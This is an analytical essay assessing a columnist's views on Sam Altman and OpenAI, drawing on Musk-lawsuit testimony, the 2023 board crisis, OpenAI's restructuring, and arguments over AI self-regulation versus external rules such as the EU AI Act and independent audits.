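The May 2024 column is Gaggi's last on Altman outside the paywall. He may have changed his opinion in later columns, if there are any. Most of the later evidence concerns the accusation Gaggi did not address, that Altman does not tell people the truth.

Much of this came out through Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he had written a 52-page memo for its independent directors before Altman's dismissal. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever admitted that much of the material had come from Murati and he had not checked all of it with the people involved. The memo is good evidence of what he believed about Altman, but weaker evidence of what Altman had done.

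Twelve former employees also asked to be heard in the case, Fortune (2025) reported. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew about the exit agreements. When Altman testified in May 2026, he had to answer claims that he was a habitual liar, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk owned a competing AI company, which gave him a strong motive to make Altman look bad. The verdict was based on the timing of the lawsuit and did not settle whether Altman was honest.

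Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) gives an example of what the executives were complaining about. Hao reports that Altman suggested to Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had agreed to let a new model skip an internal safety review. When Murati asked the head of the legal team, he did not know where Altman had got that idea. This could have been a misunderstanding, but it concerned the sort of precaution that Gaggi accused Altman of dropping. The book covers much more than Altman, and the review in *AI's raw nerves* (Il Sole 24 Ore) treats his dismissal and return mainly as a failure of governance.

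In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. Il Post covered it for Italian readers in *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* ("Not even the people who work with Sam Altman trust him", 2026), and summarized it as portraying him as a chronic liar.

*The cynicism of the AI giants* (2026), a column in the Catalan newspaper Ara, describes how Altman responded when Farrow and Marantz asked him whether running an AI company takes more integrity than running other businesses. He had always said yes before, but this time he answered that many businesses can have a great effect on society. OpenAI's press office then sent a correction saying that it did require a high level of integrity. Ara's columnist considers the uncorrected answer the sincere one, and although it was certainly evasive, that doesn't make it a lie.

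The same columnist lists changes at OpenAI that are more relevant to what Gaggi wrote in 2024. The company had closed more safety teams, including one meant to prepare society for advanced AI, and had dropped the word "safety" from the description of its activities in its tax filings. These changes make Gaggi's judgement about precautions look better now than when he made it.

Gaggi's account of how Altman changed looks weaker. He describes an idealist who gave in to Silicon Valley after winning his job back in November 2023. But Sutskever's memo and Hao's example both concern Altman's behaviour before he was dismissed, and Sutskever testified that he had been thinking of proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. Sutskever was therefore considering it by late 2022, a few months before Gaggi told his readers that Altman was sincere.

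## Whether AI companies can regulate themselves

In February 2023 Gaggi gave two reasons why he thought self-regulation was not enough. One company's limits do not bind its competitors, as he thought DALL-E 2's rivals had shown, and a company with good intentions can still release something harmful. Both reasons hold whether or not Altman was honest. Gaggi took disinformation experts' warnings about ChatGPT as further proof that a company's own rules were not enough. He did not say who should make better rules or what those rules should require.

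In November 2023, after OpenAI dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days, Gaggi added that non-profit control had also failed. This argument is bolder than his February ones and easier to dispute.

### The third utopia

Gaggi treated OpenAI as the latest of three digital utopias. The first was the free internet of John Perry Barlow, who told governments in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) that they had no right to rule online and that internet users would write their own social contract. The second was the belief of Google, Facebook and others that search engines and social networks would be enough to make people better. Gaggi wrote that those companies had gone from serving the common good to maximizing profit, a change that OpenAI's charitable structure was meant to prevent. The third was Altman's promise to develop, without external rules, an AI that would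 benefit everyone because it came from a company with no shareholders and no profits. Gaggi thought the chaos of the previous week had already shown that this promise was utopian, whatever the new board's investigation might find.

The comparison is too generous to Barlow and a little unfair to OpenAI. Barlow wanted governments to stay away and offered only good will in their place. OpenAI's founders shared Gaggi's distrust of profit and set up a legal device to restrain it. That device may have been bad, but somebody could in principle design a better one.

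Gaggi's description was also out of date. OpenAI had taken investors' money since 2019, so by 2023 "without shareholders and without profits" applied only to the charity at the top. Altman had also supported government regulation. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that he favoured creating an agency to license the most capable AI systems, setting safety tests that a model must pass before release, and requiring independent audits. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical review of the former director's claims, includes the exchange. The United States had no such agency, so OpenAI was indeed working without external rules of that kind, but Altman had not made their absence part of his promise.

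One board crisis can disprove the idea that a charitable board is enough to protect an AI company from commercial pressure, but it cannot show that every limit a company sets for itself will fail. Like Gaggi, an article in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, drew the broader lesson, describing the turmoil as a sign of the shortcomings of self-regulation.

### What OpenAI says

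OpenAI's defence starts with its need for money. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that the founders, including Musk, decided they needed a for-profit company to attract talent and large investments. The funding figures support this. In *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, Luciano-Adams (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk supplied 28 per cent of the charity's funding between 2015 and 2020. Musk gave 38 million dollars, so the total must have been around 136 million. Microsoft has invested 13 billion since 2019.

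The mission may not have required spending on that scale. Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that commercial products needed massive computing power but that the mission did not necessarily need it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A charity that only studied AI safety would have been much cheaper to run, though it would have had less influence over how other companies built their models.

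In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, OpenAI also argued that releasing steadily stronger systems gives the public and the company time to learn about safety while the stakes are still fairly low. This is sensible as long as the company can tell a small step from a large one. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a small step. When some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, the highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users in five days.

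OpenAI's support for licensing has wavered. In August 2024 the company opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, arguing that such rules should be federal. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, though he had proposed something very close to it two years earlier.

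### The directors who dismissed Altman

Gaggi wrote that the "conspirators" expressed pessimistic fears about the unethical use of AI with the ideological rigidity of effective altruism. The four directors who voted to dismiss Altman were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* notes that Toner and McCauley had worked in the effective altruism movement. Gaggi's description therefore fits half of the four at most, and Toner and McCauley would not have had a majority without Sutskever and D'Angelo.

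Toner wrote after leaving the board that the decision concerned its ability to supervise the company, an explanation that has little to do with ideology. She said the directors did not want to slow OpenAI's work. In *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident* (Robison, 2023), she adds that the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. According to Fortune (2024), she also denied that a technical advance had frightened the board. McCauley testified similarly in 2026 that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but that the board could do its job only if the company's leaders kept it informed.

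Toner had an obvious interest in this version, and the sceptical review of her claims found little documentary support for most of them at the time. According to the review, the board did learn from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, but nobody had shown that the directors had asked for advance notice of such things. Later testimony helped Toner on this point. Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out, said at the trial that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about the lack of communication (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis was hardly neutral either, since she is the mother of several of Musk's children and his lawyers called her as a witness.

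During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, which is the best evidence for Gaggi's word "rigidity". In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever confirmed the exchange under oath and said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case. Her answer was a disastrous thing to tell people whose jobs were at stake, but it was less strange as a reading of OpenAI's documents, because the company's 2018 charter promises to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

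Gaggi seems to have absorbed some of the investors' view of the affair. Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism that same week. Yet Toner and McCauley ended up agreeing with Gaggi. On 26 May 2024, two days after his harshest column on Altman, they wrote in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. That September, Toner told the Senate that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line" (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024).

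### The case against regulation

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in many AI companies, including OpenAI, rejects the idea that AI needs a supervisor. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he wrote that AI is a machine with no wishes of its own, that existing laws already cover most of its possible misuses, and that the greatest danger is China getting ahead. He wanted companies of every size to build AI as fast as they could. A manifesto he published that October went further, arguing that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

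Andreessen distrusts Altman's requests for rules at least as much as Gaggi does. Andreessen compares executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, because a licence that only large companies can afford would protect them from start-ups. His suspicion is reasonable when applied to a licensing agency that OpenAI itself proposed, but less persuasive against rules that apply only to the largest developers, or that require disclosure and let the company decide whether to release.

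Toner told the Senate that the argument about China was weaker than it looked, since Chinese developers were far from overtaking American ones. They have come much closer since then, but under rules that have required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment since August 2023. Their progress is therefore poor evidence that regulation stops a country from catching up.

Altman and Andreessen differ less in practice than they did in 2023. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws in the American states.

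### Did non-profit control fail, or did it lose a fight?

Gaggi blames OpenAI's structure. The directors' defenders could answer that it worked as intended until the staff and Microsoft overpowered the board, and Altman's defenders could answer that the directors used it badly.

There is plenty of evidence that the old directors handled Altman's dismissal incompetently. According to the summary of WilmerHale's review that OpenAI published in March 2024, they acted within their broad discretion, but on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and they did not expect the decision to destabilize the company. Sutskever, who voted for it, later said that the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. Brockman, the board's chairman, was not on the call in which the others dismissed Altman, which the governance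 specialist consulted by Fortune (2023) could hardly believe. The staff complained that they never received any written evidence.

Toner said the directors acted in secret because they feared that Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. Sutskever testified that he kept his memo from Altman because Altman would have made the discussions disappear. The directors could still have explained themselves once the dismissal was public, but they barely tried.

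One weakness of the WilmerHale summary is that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, oversaw the review, as OpenAI (2023) announced. But Taylor conceded that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

Even if the directors had prepared well, they would still have faced about 95 per cent of the staff threatening to resign, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offering jobs to anyone who left. Many employees were also waiting to sell shares they could not otherwise trade. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) notes that within days Altman was back and the sale was on track again. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". A well-argued case might have won over some of the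 staff, but a board that needs its largest investor's consent cannot do the job OpenAI's structure was designed for. Gaggi was right to see a fault in the design. Altman came close to admitting it in 2024, when he said that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work".

At the end of 2024 OpenAI planned to give up non-profit control altogether, then reversed itself after what Built In's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Era Begins. Can It Stay True to Its Mission?* calls a fierce backlash. Under the restructuring of October 2025, the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. This power is more useful than what the old board had, because the foundation can stop a product without dismissing anyone.

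Gaggi's utopia was a company without shareholders, though the foundation is now one of OpenAI's largest. It owns about 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth some 130 billion dollars at the time, and Microsoft owns 27 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). Taylor, who chairs the board, presents the foundation's stake as an advantage in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), writing that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the foundation will have for its philanthropy. By the same logic, delaying a profitable model would cost the foundation money. The foundation's directors would also largely be overruling themselves, because they sit on the company's board.

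Musk's lawsuit could have clarified what the charity's directors owe to its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a non-profit board can appropriately dismiss a chief executive who it judges is not advancing the mission. He also said that OpenAI's charity had given up a great deal in 2023 and 2025 without properly evaluating what it got in return. Musk's side was paying him 1,500 dollars an hour, and his opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their facts. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether there was anything the charity could not afford to do now that its stake was worth about 200 billion dollars, and Schizer replied that the charity could have had more.

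The jury answered none of these questions. It took two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year limit, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk promised to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact and had substantial evidence for its finding.

The full WilmerHale report would help settle this disagreement, because it should show whether the directors had evidence that could have persuaded the staff. It would be a better test if the foundation blocked a lucrative model against the wishes of the company's managers and investors, and its directors kept their seats afterwards.

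### Do outside rules work better?

In August 2026, after failures involving AI companies' agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, an article in Fortune (2026) argued for independent verification modeled on financial audits. The writer pointed out that testing organizations such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of the expertise, and that insurers cannot price the risk of a catastrophe without an assessment they trust. Toner had asked the Senate for similar measures in 2024: licensed auditors, compulsory reporting of tests and incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers, and clear liability for harm. These proposals supply the detail that Gaggi left out. Most of them do not require officials to know how to make a model safe, which Toner believes nobody knows yet.

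Events have supported his February point about competitors. Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI, and OpenAI took its place "without many scruples", as the Italian lawyer Laura Turini put it in Startmag's *The battle between Musk and Altman ends up in court*. Anthropic showed that a company can keep to its own limits even when it loses business by doing so, but the government found another supplier.

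The companies could try to avoid this problem by agreeing on common limits. If every serious competitor joined, a cautious company would no longer lose customers to a reckless one. But the companies would be choosing their own limits, and somebody would have to check the results. Without an outside body to enforce it, the agreement would still be self-regulation, and Gaggi's objection would apply again as soon as one member cheated.

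The European Union's AI Act, the obvious place to look for the effects of outside rules, has been slow to take effect. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, but it gave the European Commission the power to fine them only from August 2026. Rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply that month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027. In May 2026 Turini thought an extension of at least part of the law was almost certain.

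OpenAI's own policies complicate Gaggi's argument. By 2024 they had forbidden high-stakes automated decisions about credit and jobs, so the company's rule came before the public one. But OpenAI can change its policies whenever it likes, and someone refused a loan in breach of them can't sue OpenAI for that reason alone.

Andreessen's side can point to some harm from regulation. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new multimodal model from the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. This is a loss for European users, but it is far from enough to show that the rules do more harm than the technology.

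So far, the attorneys general of California and Delaware have had the clearest effect on OpenAI of any outside authorities, by applying ordinary charity law. OpenAI needed their cooperation for its restructuring, spent nearly a year in talks with them, and made several changes as a result. They had this power because a charity controlled OpenAI, and they would not have it over Google or Meta. This limits how far Andreessen could use the case to argue that existing law is enough.

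It would help to know whether European officials learn of serious incidents that the companies had kept to themselves, and whether those officials can make a company change or withdraw a model before it does harm. This would be more useful than comparing accident rates in Europe and America, which would not settle the argument because the companies sell much the same models in both. Testing Andreessen's claim would require counting the useful products that the rules delayed or prevented and weighing them against the harm the rules avoided.
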